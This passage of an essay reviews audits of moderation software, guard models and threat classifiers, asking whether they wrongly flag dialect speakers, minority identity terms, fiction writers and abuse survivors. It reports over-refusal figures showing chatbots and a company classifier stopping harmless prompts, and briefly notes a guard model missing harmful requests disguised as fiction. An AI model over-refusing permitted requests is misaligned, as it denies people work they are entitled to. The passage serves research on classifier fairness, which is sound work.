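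Kim and colleagues take the Indian English result as a sign that filters penalize the features of marginalized dialects rather than any unfamiliar grammar. Jamaican English doesn't fit that explanation well, because NSFW-T flagged it least of all. Indian English did fare worse than standard English with PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a safety instruction to each request. About 40 percent of harmless Indian English requests produced pictures that strayed far from what the user had asked for, compared with 20 percent of standard English ones. That measure is crude, because a change of style or layout can also count as straying.

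OpenAI's service erred the other way, catching 30.0 percent of the harmful requests in Standard American English but 26.9 percent in African American English and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English. Such a filter would wrongly flag dialect speakers less often, but it would also miss more of the threats made against them in dialect.

OpenAI's false-positive rates cannot show whether its service is fair to harmless users, because they rest on so few errors. Rates of 0.21 percent and 0.09 percent on 2,400 requests amount to about five requests and two. A test of this size might easily miss a doubled error rate for one dialect. It might also miss one in a threat classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would wrongly flag only two or three texts in such a test.

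The cause seems easier to fix than the varied results suggest. Kim and colleagues retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on standard English only, and its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When 1 percent of the training examples were in dialect, the average gap fell to about 0.1 points. But the test was easy, because the same language model wrote the dialect text for both training and testing.

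No native speaker checked that GPT-5.4's dialect sounded natural. It turned "soft window light" into "soft light comin' through da window" and a "minimalist bedroom" into a "plain lil' bedroom," and real users may write nothing like that. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides better matched pairs. A language model translated real tweets in the dialect into standard English, and three native speakers checked the results. The paper uses these pairs to show that six open models prefer standard English even when the user writes in dialect. Nobody seems to have run a guard model or a threat classifier on both versions of these tweets.

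### Guard models

Guard models, which label the inputs and outputs of another model as safe or unsafe, are closer to the software that screens chats. Most audits of these models have varied something other than English dialect. Sabadin and colleagues, for example, tested two guard models across eleven languages.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models over web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two of the three agreed moderately with a plain list of sexual words, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer software can evidently still behave partly like a word list, the behavior that caused problems with dialect in 2019. But the study tested the effect of what a sentence mentions, not how its author writes. Testing of commercial services has had similar gaps. *Lost in Moderation*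 (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier functional test of Perspective left out dialects.

The closest experiment on chatbots found that they were less cautious with requests written in dialect. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models refused more often when a user's profile said he was a Black man, but almost never refused when the request was instead written in African American or Singaporean English. They suggest that safety training makes models respond to explicit words about identity but not to the way a person writes.

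That finding covers refusals rather than flags, and only one sentence of instructions was in dialect each time. A model may answer a question and still associate the person asking with negative traits. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It tested ten language models from several parts of the world. Nine attached more negative adjectives to African American English in a scenario about a neighbor, and all ten did so in one about a roommate.

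A threat classifier has to judge the person as well as the request, so this second result may be the more worrying one. Classifiers can also misread emotion. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion-detection models were more likely to falsely detect anger and disgust in texts with many features of African American English, and less likely to falsely detect joy. A company that uses anger as one sign of danger could introduce this error even if it never scores texts for toxicity. The effect would depend on how much weight anger is given, which companies do not publish.

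### Reading threats in Chicago

Toxicity, refusals and anger are stand-ins for the threats a classifier is supposed to find. Research on young people in Chicago comes closer. Desmond Patton, a social-work researcher at Columbia University, and his colleagues wanted software that could find signs of coming violence in tweets by young people with gang ties. They began with the tweets of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old who called herself a gang member and "shooter" and was killed in April 2014. She had posted more than 27,000 tweets, about love, happiness and grief as well as violence.

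The researchers thought they needed help interpreting these tweets. In *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), two young Chicagoans interpreted Barnes's posts before social workers coded them as aggression, threat or grief. The next dataset, in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), had 4,936 tweets by Barnes, the people she talked to most, and similar users. Social-work researchers labeled the tweets, and young people from the area settled disagreements about the labels.

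Even in this group, only 329 tweets, or 7 percent, were labeled as aggression, while 734 expressed loss. The aggression label covered insults, bragging, wariness and challenges to authority as well as threats, so the number of real threats must have been smaller, and a threat classifier trained on that label would also learn to flag bragging.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared outsiders with local readers. Two Black Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker at a violence-prevention group, labeled 1,851 tweets with images. Two social-work students, one Black and one white, labeled the same tweets. Before labeling, the students studied the area's gang history, watched twenty accounts for a week and practiced on 100 posts, probably more preparation than most chat reviewers get for any one community.

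The two students mostly agreed on which tweets expressed loss, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On aggression, their correlation was only 0.23. The two Chicagoans had a higher correlation on aggression, 0.54, but still often disagreed. The correlation between the students and the Chicagoans was 0.38. With just two people in each group, the study cannot separate local knowledge from individual habit, and its figures measure agreement rather than truth. They still suggest that readers agree least on aggression, the category a threat reviewer cares about most.

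In interviews, the Chicagoans explained some of the differences. One recognized a handmade card as the kind people send from prison and labeled the tweet "loss". Both recognized the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell a hand sign that claims membership in a gang from one that insults the gang.

Local knowledge can make a post look more innocent or more threatening, and *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) gives examples of both. The students took raised middle fingers as disrespectful, while the Chicagoans thought them neutral. Other hand signs looked more aggressive to people who knew which gang the signs insulted. Local readers would therefore clear some harmless people and flag some threats that outsiders miss, so a company could not count on them to reduce the number of flags.

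A reviewer at OpenAI can read the surrounding conversation and earlier activity on the account, which could make a chat easier to judge than a tweet that may contain only a few words and a photo. But a chat has no replies from friends to show that a line was a joke, which could make it harder to judge. People may also write more formally to a chatbot than to friends, in which case fewer dialect features would reach the classifier than the Twitter studies suggest.

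An outsider would struggle to test any of this on a real threat classifier. Someone who typed the same violent message into ChatGPT in two dialects would get no score back. They might see no sign that either version was flagged, or they might lose the account. If the message was convincing enough, the test could lead to a referral. OpenAI could run the comparison without that risk by asking native speakers to rewrite already flagged chats in another dialect, then scoring both versions.

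## Are minority groups flagged for the words they use about themselves?

Toxicity classifiers have misjudged the words people use for themselves, as well as dialect. Older classifiers gave high scores to sentences as mild as "I am a gay man." Current language models seldom do that, but some still flag reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Here too, the evidence comes from software that detects rudeness or hate speech (abuse aimed at people because of their race, religion, sexuality or a similar trait), not from threat classifiers.

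### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to its source. They worked at Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, and trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Early versions of the classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to clearly harmless sentences that contained certain identity words.

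Those words were overrepresented in the toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then roughly 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The last column below gives the same estimate for other words. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

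| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity was therefore right more often than not on its own training data. "Muslim" was a weaker signal, since about four in five comments containing it were harmless, but the word was still twice as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council show the resulting toxicity scores. The sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 out of 1, and a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

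Dixon and colleagues measured the problem with sentence templates that had a gap for an identity word. Some templates were harmless with any word in the gap, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all ___". The researchers filled the gaps from a list of about 50 words to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, and compared the false-positive rates across words.

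They then added to the training data 4,620 Wikipedia passages that used the overrepresented words harmlessly. The variation in false-positive rates between words fell by 29 percent, while overall performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The fix was easy but partial, and it worked only for words the researchers had thought to list.

A threat classifier could develop the same fault in a slightly different way. People who threaten violence often name the group they want to hurt, so examples of real threats may contain "Jews," "Muslims" or "trans" far more often than ordinary chats do. Unless the training data also has plenty of harmless chats with those words, a Muslim user asking about prayer times would start with a higher score than someone asking about train schedules. The size of the difference would depend on the company's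 data, which nobody outside the company has seen.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguished biased scores from unfair outcomes. Suppose a classifier scores comments containing "gay" too high. If a website deletes comments above a threshold, people who use the word lose comments. But if moderators read high-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, those people's comments appear sooner. A flag from a threat classifier offers no such benefit, since at best a stranger reads the conversation and dismisses the flag.

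### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score real Twitter posts by prominent American drag queens rather than template sentences. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the accounts of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to "mock impoliteness," the friendly insults that LGBTQ people trade and that, according to earlier linguistic research, help them cope with hostility.

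The comparison became well known, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate. If toxicity means rudeness, a white nationalist who writes courteously may deserve a low score and still be dangerous, while a drag queen's joke about a friend's wig may count as rude. The study is therefore better evidence that rudeness is a poor guide to hostility than that the software misapplied its own definition. It is less relevant to threat classifiers, because mock insults rarely involve a plan to hurt anyone. Those classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag jokes that use violent language, such as telling a friend you will kill them for wearing that.

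### Reclaimed slurs in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test meant to expose this kind of mistake. The researchers interviewed 21 employees of organizations that monitor online hate or support its victims, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 categories. Eighteen categories contain hate speech, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as those that use a reclaimed slur or quote hate speech to condemn it. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped those on which more than one disagreed with the intended label.

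They ran the test on four systems. Two were classifiers they built from BERT, an early language model, and trained on the same two collections of tweets that produced the large dialect gaps in 2019. The other two were commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged as hateful.

| Kind of sentence | Should it be flagged? | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
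|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | No | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | No | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | No | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary swearing | No | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Direct threat against a group | Yes | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 4.5% |

The systems were right about reclaimed slurs only 18.5 to 39.5 percent of the time, but almost always right about swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. SiftNinja wrongly flagged 66 of the 81 reclaimed slurs but flagged only six of 133 direct threats, which included sentences announcing a plan to shoot someone. Software that works largely from a list of slurs would produce similar results.

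The first BERT classifier had the best score on reclaimed slurs, but its correct answers all came from sentences with one of two words. It was right about 17 of the 19 sentences with a reclaimed racial slur and all 15 with "bitch," and wrong about all 47 with words for gay people. The second BERT classifier, which had the same design but was trained on different tweets, was wrong about all 19 sentences with the racial slur. A single score for reclaimed slurs can hide the fact that a classifier works for one community and fails completely for another.

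HateCheck's labels also limit what it can show about threats. Its category for abuse aimed at individuals includes the sentence "I will hurt you," which is labeled non-hateful because it doesn't target anyone for belonging to a group. A threat classifier should give that sentence some weight. A high score on HateCheck therefore wouldn't show that a system detects threats, but a low score on reclaimed slurs would be a reason to worry about any system trained on similar data.

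### Commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues checked whether companies that sell moderation software had dealt with these well-known faults. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five services, using four collections of text that earlier researchers had labeled. The share of harmless texts that a service flagged depended heavily on the collection.

| Service | ToxiGen: partly machine-written, mostly implicit hate | Civil Comments: longer comments | SBIC: stereotypes and implicit hate | HateXplain: short posts, explicit hate |
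|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |

OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of the harmless HateXplain posts, against about 0.2 percent of the harmless picture requests in the 2026 dialect audit. The service may have changed between the two tests, but most of the difference probably comes from the texts. Harmless HateXplain posts are often crude and full of slurs, while the picture requests describe things like bedrooms. A company that tests its threat classifier on a random sample of chats could accurately report a tiny false-positive rate and learn little about how often it wrongly flags the users whose chats look most like threats.

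Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The audit found that the services also tended to flag harmless text about Black and LGBTQ people.

Hartmann and colleagues then ran a version of Dixon's experiment. Using 34 pairs of words, they replaced the name of a minority group with that of the corresponding majority in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while broader LGBTQ labels raised it by 0.05. Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score a little. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The newer data still had the problem that Dixon and colleagues had identified as the cause. Of the HateXplain sentences that contained the audit's neutral words for minorities, 85 percent were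 labeled as hate speech.

Google's service flagged many harmless sentences about Muslims, but swapping words showed no large penalty for the word "Muslim" itself. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false flags. A company that tested its classifier only on a short list of group names could miss this problem.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives. For OpenAI's service, 15 percent were neutral sentences in which only the group's name seemed to have triggered the flag, 10 percent were reclaimed words, and 6 percent were replies that challenged hate speech. Another 10 percent looked to them like hate speech that the original annotators had missed, and they could not decide about 13 percent. Part of the false-positive rate in any such audit comes from people disagreeing about what the text means.

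### The same sentence with seven groups

The newest audit gives the strongest reason to think that plain identity words now matter less. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four current language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model to label a sentence as hateful or not and give a reason. All four got at least 95 percent right, averaged across hateful and harmless sentences.

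GLM still seemed to treat Black people worse than other groups. It wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about them, compared with at most 3.6 percent for any other group. But HateCheck doesn't contain the same sentences for every group, so Wang and Song repeated the comparison with 421 templates in which only the group's name changes. The templates cover women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. On the 96 harmless templates, GLM's error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points higher than its average for the other six groups.

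Even that remainder is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.8 points. GLM made 13 errors on harmless statements about Black people, but eight involved reclaimed slurs, which the shared templates leave out, so the remainder reflects at most five errors. The other three models showed little or no excess for most groups. This evidence is too weak to support a claim that current language models flag people merely for mentioning that they are Black or gay.

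HateCheck has 19 sentences in which a Black speaker uses a reclaimed racial slur without hostility. GLM wrongly flagged eight of them, or about 42 percent. That is a big improvement on Perspective, which got all 19 wrong in December 2020. But GLM was still about nine times as likely to flag these sentences as other harmless sentences about Black people, where it made five errors in roughly 106.

Wang and Song attribute the 10.4 percent to the makeup of the test, which is mostly right as an account of how GLM reacts to the word "Black." That doesn't mean Black users are safe from the error. Holding the wording constant shows whether the model penalizes a group's name, but not whether it penalizes the group's way of talking, because the comparison excludes any sentence that only one group would say. Someone who uses a reclaimed word every day gets flagged for that word whether or not an identical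 sentence exists for immigrants.

The 10.4 percent figure also doesn't measure what Black users would experience, because HateCheck's designers chose how often the slur appears. It is in about 15 percent of the test's harmless sentences about Black people. If a user wrote it in one message out of a hundred, GLM's two error rates imply that the word would add less than half a percentage point to the share of harmless messages flagged. If half the messages contained it, about 23 percent of harmless messages would be flagged. The average for a whole group could look acceptable even if the classifier often flagged a minority within it, probably younger and more informal writers.

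The audit also found that Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM cleared a sentence saying the writer was going to murder "that woman," giving the reason that it was a "hyperbolic expression of frustration." When the sentence said "trans person" instead, GLM flagged it, giving the reason that it was an "explicit threat of violence." This is a single example, GLM was asked about hate speech rather than threats, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, if a threat classifier judged intent this way, the same angry sentence would get one user reviewed and another ignored, depending on whom they were angry with.

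Four models from one country can't represent all language models, and guard models may do worse. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, two of them guard models, in eleven languages, using pairs of sentences that look alike but differ in whether they are harmful. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so upgrading to a more capable system could widen the gap in accuracy between users of different languages.

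### When religion or politics is the signal

In the cases so far, software learned a false signal from lopsided data, but people have also chosen false signals themselves. From 2014 to 2016 the Boston Police Department used Geofeedia, a service that searched social media posts by location and keyword and emailed alerts for matches. Eledroos and Crockford (2018) analyzed about 1,900 of those alerts for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that had obtained them through a public records request.

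Around 67 percent of the alerts came from a category the police named "Islamic Extremist Terminology." It included "ISIS," but also ordinary Arabic words such as "ummah," meaning community. One alert flagged an invitation to Muslims to join the annual Walk for Hunger. The police also tracked "#muslimlivesmatter," and during a trial in November 2014 they tracked "protest," "Ferguson" and "#blacklivesmatter." That search flagged a Facebook post by a city councilor, Tito Jackson, about homelessness and racial inequality.

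Eledroos and Crockford found no post among about 1,900 alerts that appeared to link its author to terrorism or other violence. Posts mentioning ISIS were jokes or comments on the news. Taken at face value, this means the alerts had a precision of zero. The ACLU campaigns against this kind of surveillance and judged the posts by their text, so a police analyst with other information might have disagreed about a few. The records also don't show whether officers investigated anybody. But generous reading alone would not easily explain why the ACLU found no plausible threat in so many alerts.

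The police called the ACLU's conclusions misguided. They told reporters that the program had helped them monitor events that might draw crowds and threaten security, according to Fox News' *report social media surveillance unfairly targeted muslims*. By that standard, an alert about a peaceful march was a success. The number of false positives depends on what the system is supposed to find. A tool bought to find terrorists can end up being used to find demonstrations. The police were also treating protesters as threats before they had the software. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the same police unit had written reports labeling antiwar protesters as domestic extremists.

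Britain's Prevent program relies on people instead of keywords. Teachers, doctors, police officers and others refer anyone they fear may be drawn into terrorism. The Home Office publishes yearly counts for England and Wales by type of concern, such as Islamist or extreme right-wing, and by outcome, including how many people go on to the Channel support scheme. OpenAI has so far left figures like these out of its referral count.

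They would still not give an error rate for Muslims. The type of concern describes the suspected ideology, not the religion of the person referred, and a Muslim teenager may be in any category or none. A referral that Channel doesn't take up isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the person may have needed a different kind of help. Comparing groups would also require knowing how many harmless people in each group could have been referred and how many people in each were at risk. Boston's 67 percent has the same gap, because it is the share of alerts that came from one set of search terms, not the share of Muslims' posts that the police collected.

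We can't tell from Geofeedia or Jigsaw's system how often a threat classifier flags Muslims or activists. Geofeedia only matched words, while a language model can consider the whole sentence. But a language model's training examples and review criteria still depend on people's judgment of what counts as suspicious. If a company used past police alerts as examples of danger, "ummah" would appear in the training data mostly in texts that somebody had already marked as bad, as "gay" did in Jigsaw's data.

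## Are novelists and abuse survivors flagged for describing violence?

Crime novelists and abuse survivors both write about violence they don't intend to commit, such as a strangling in a novel or a survivor's account of someone trying to strangle her. A classifier that scores a text's content without accounting for why the user wrote it can't distinguish either of them from a person planning an attack.

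The closest studies tested moderation services or guard models, or counted how often chatbots refuse requests. None tested threat classifiers. Their error rates show which texts similar software gets wrong, but not how often OpenAI or any other company flags a novelist.

### Television scripts

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, collected 1,392 summaries of first-season episodes from 100 television shows popular in the United States. They replaced most characters' and actors' names so that a model couldn't just recall the episode, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to write a script from each summary. They ran these scripts, and 81 real scripts from the same shows for comparison, through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an earlier version of the service that the 2026 dialect audit tested. The endpoint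 scored each text in eleven categories and flagged it if any score passed that category's threshold.

The endpoint flagged 69.1 percent of the real scripts, 18.6 percent of those written by GPT-3.5 and 17.2 percent of those written by GPT-4. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating that warns only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children. Scores were by far the highest for violence. The five shows whose GPT-3.5 scripts it flagged most often were *Game of Thrones* and four superhero series, including *Daredevil* and *Gotham*. Crime, horror and fantasy raised the chance of a flag, while mystery lowered it, perhaps because the killing in a mystery often happens offstage.

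The endpoint may have been right by its own rules, because it has a category for violence and a fight scene contains violence. The audit is therefore good evidence that software can detect violence in a story, but weaker evidence that a threat classifier would mistake the story for a plan.

Length probably explains part of the gap between real and generated scripts. The real ones averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt that Mahomed and colleagues chose produced scripts of about 576 words in their trials. A longer text has more passages that a filter could flag, so novelists who paste in whole chapters may be flagged more often.

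The endpoint also flagged many scripts whose prompts it had passed. When the researchers supplied a short or medium-length summary, the resulting script was more likely to be flagged than the request, which means the chatbot had added the violence. A threat classifier that scores a whole conversation could therefore flag a novelist for lines that ChatGPT wrote, unless the company sets it to weigh the user's messages and the chatbot's replies differently.

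### Plot summaries and real chats

Two later studies give a better idea of how often such software errs on stories. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five moderation services on thousands of film and television plots, treating a plot as harmless if the film or episode was rated PG-13, the television equivalent, or milder. It pooled the plots with texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation software, and compared the results with those on short online comments.

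| Service | Harmless plots and OpenAI texts wrongly flagged | Harmless online comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 3% | 20% |
| Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta | 6% | 20% |
| Anthropic's Claude, with moderation instructions | 8% | 60% |

These rates are far lower than the 69 percent for real scripts, even though both studies included OpenAI's service. A Wikipedia plot summary mentions that a man shoots his brother, while the script contains the argument, the threats and the shooting. A novelist's chat probably looks more like the script. Proebsting and colleagues also found that every service except Llama Guard wrongly flagged longer texts more often, even though plots as a group were wrongly flagged less often than comments.

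Violence was still the main cause of the errors on stories. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts per service and found a violent theme in 24 to 32 of them for four of the five services, but in only 11 for Llama Guard, where many of the flagged plots looked entirely benign. The services were also more likely to mark harmless text about disability as self-harm.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people held with ChatGPT models on a free website between April 2023 and May 2024, after agreeing to publication. A language model classified 34 percent of the 573,453 English conversations as containing requests for fiction. WildChat's creators had already labeled a conversation "toxic" if either OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged any message in it,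 including the chatbot's.

| | Conversations | Labeled toxic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 195,271 | 67,744 | 35% |
| Everything else | 378,182 | 27,126 | 7% |

The second row shows the totals minus fiction. Fiction chats were about five times as likely as other chats to be labeled, and they made up 71 percent of all labeled chats. If a company sent every labeled chat to a human reviewer, most of what the reviewer read would be fiction.

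That comparison doesn't give a false-positive rate, because nobody checked which labels were right. Gupta and colleagues counted erotica and roleplay as fiction, and 27 percent of the fiction chats were sexually explicit, so sexual content may explain more of the labels than violence does. A threat classifier that ignored sexual content would flag far fewer of these chats. The website also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits.

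The study is more useful for showing who would be flagged. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 percent of the fiction chats. Some requested variations on the same story for months, and one had more than 30 similar conversations about a time-traveling news editor named Meredith Lexington. If those stories had been about a stalker, a classifier might have flagged every version, and the repetition might have looked like the fixation on violence that now leads ChatGPT to end a chat.

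### Refusals are not referrals

Most recent research on harmless requests measures refusals. When a chatbot refuses to write a murder scene, the writer doesn't get the scene, but the refusal doesn't necessarily lead anyone to read the chat or call the police. A chatbot could also write the scene while a separate classifier flags the conversation.

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for six chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It separates refusals written by the model from cases where the company's own classifier stops the request before the model can finish an answer, which users see as the same failure. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a substantial share of classifier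 stops.

| Collection of harmless prompts | Prompts | Refusals written by the six models | Opus 5 prompts stopped by the company's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| PHTest, harmless part | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 3.3% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2–11.9% | 10.1% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |

Models now get nearly perfect scores on XSTest, an older test, but they still do worse on tests with harder prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for about three quarters of Opus 5's failures to answer. Across the whole study, the classifier stopped 517 of 5,914 harmless prompts, or 8.7 percent.

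The last column gives an unusually direct view of the errors a company's classifier makes on a live service. The classifier probably looks for requests that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, rather than for people with a grudge, so its error rates don't carry over to threat detection. The difference between those rates is more informative, because the same software wrongly stopped about 1 percent of one set of harmless prompts and 17 percent of another set that sounded more dangerous. A threat classifier would probably have a higher error rate on thrillers than on most harmless writing.

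Guard models can make similar errors when they flag prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new guard model labeled 4 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts unsafe, or about ten of 250. But a good score on XSTest may be a poor predictor of results on other tests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models' XSTest results had a weak negative correlation (−0.16) with how often the same models refused a newly generated set of harmless questions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. A company faces the same trade-off when it lowers the threshold of a threat classifier.

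All these tests rely mainly on short, separate prompts, while a novelist may write thousands of words to a chatbot about one set of characters. The extra text could help a classifier recognize the writing as fiction, or it could make a flag more likely by adding more descriptions of violence.

A chatbot can also refuse a request because it misjudges the writer. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who used chatbots to write jokes, one participant said a model wouldn't produce dark material "because it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide." Threat classifiers look for danger to the user as well as to others, so this mistake resembles a false positive more than an ordinary refusal does.

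### Authors who say OpenAI banned them

Some self-described authors have posted on OpenAI's forum about losing their accounts. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, seeyoshirun wrote that OpenAI had closed a paid account for breaking its rules on child sexual abuse material. The user said that the account had been used for adult romance and erotica in which every character in a sexual scene was at least 22, and that OpenAI rejected the appeal after 16 minutes. A staff member on the forum then took up the case. In *My ChatGPT account Access has been terminated. I need some help*, a user who claims to be a South Korean novelist and cartoonist blamed a chat that ChatGPT had judged inappropriate, but didn't say what was in it.

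These posts are unconfirmed because nobody outside OpenAI can check the chats, and a person who really broke the rules might tell the same story. The people who post are also self-selected, and an author whose chat a reviewer read and cleared would probably never know to post about it. Neither user said that OpenAI had treated them as violent. The posts show that some people who call themselves authors blame the software for a ban, but not how often such bans happen or whether violent fiction causes them.

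Some people present real plans as fiction, and *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model missed harmful requests placed inside elaborate invented stories. A user's claim to be writing a novel therefore can't rule out a threat.

### What survivors write

Survivors' chats may be harder to judge than novels, because the violence in them is real. A survivor may name the man who hurt her, his street, the weapon he keeps, and the date he gets out of jail or she plans to leave. OpenAI used to look for a target, means and timing before it referred a user to the police, and her chat could contain all three even if she had no plan to hurt him.

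Survivors write at least four kinds of text that could set off a threat classifier. When they paste an abuser's threat and ask for advice, the classifier might attribute the threat to the wrong person. When they recount what happened to them, it might mistake a past assault for a future one. When they imagine revenge, it might mistake an angry fantasy for a decision. When they ask how to defend themselves, the question may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a question about how to attack someone.

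None of the studies described here measured how often a threat classifier flags abuse survivors. The evidence comes from related problems, and its quality varies by type of text.

### Pasting an abuser's threat

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. A man who texts his wife "I will kill you" uses those words, and she mentions them when she shows the text to a friend.

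In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could distinguish using hateful or false claims from mentioning them. They tested it on counterspeech, replies that challenge such claims and often repeat them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech. When asked to find hate speech, it labeled 8.9 percent of the replies hateful, compared with 11.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 20 percent for Perspective.

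GPT-4 labeled 28.6 percent of the replies with quotation marks hateful, compared with 7.2 percent of those without. These percentages are consistent with two replies out of seven and six out of 83, so chance could explain the gap. But replies to false claims about vaccines and other subjects showed the same pattern, with error rates of 25 percent with quotation marks and 9.8 percent without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If they are right, a survivor who copies a threat exactly, as the police would want her to, may be more likely to be flagged than one who paraphrases it.

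GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on replies to false claims when the writer objected strongly, with words such as "lies" or "misleading." Experts wrote the replies to hate speech that the researchers used, and those replies argue openly with what they quote. A frightened person may paste a threatening message without quotation marks and add only "what do I do?" The software then has fewer signs that the person is reporting the message, so the error rates for counterspeech may understate how often it misjudges survivors.

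Newer models probably do better, judging by Wang and Song's results on HateCheck, which includes quoted hate speech. Even GPT-4 improved when Gligorić and colleagues simply changed the prompt to explain the difference between use and mention, give examples and ask the model to reason step by step. Its false-positive rate on the replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80 to 77.6 percent. A company could give a threat classifier similar instructions, but the survivor's message raises a further problem that counterspeech doesn't, because somebody has still threatened her even when the software correctly decides that she is quoting.

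### Recounting abuse

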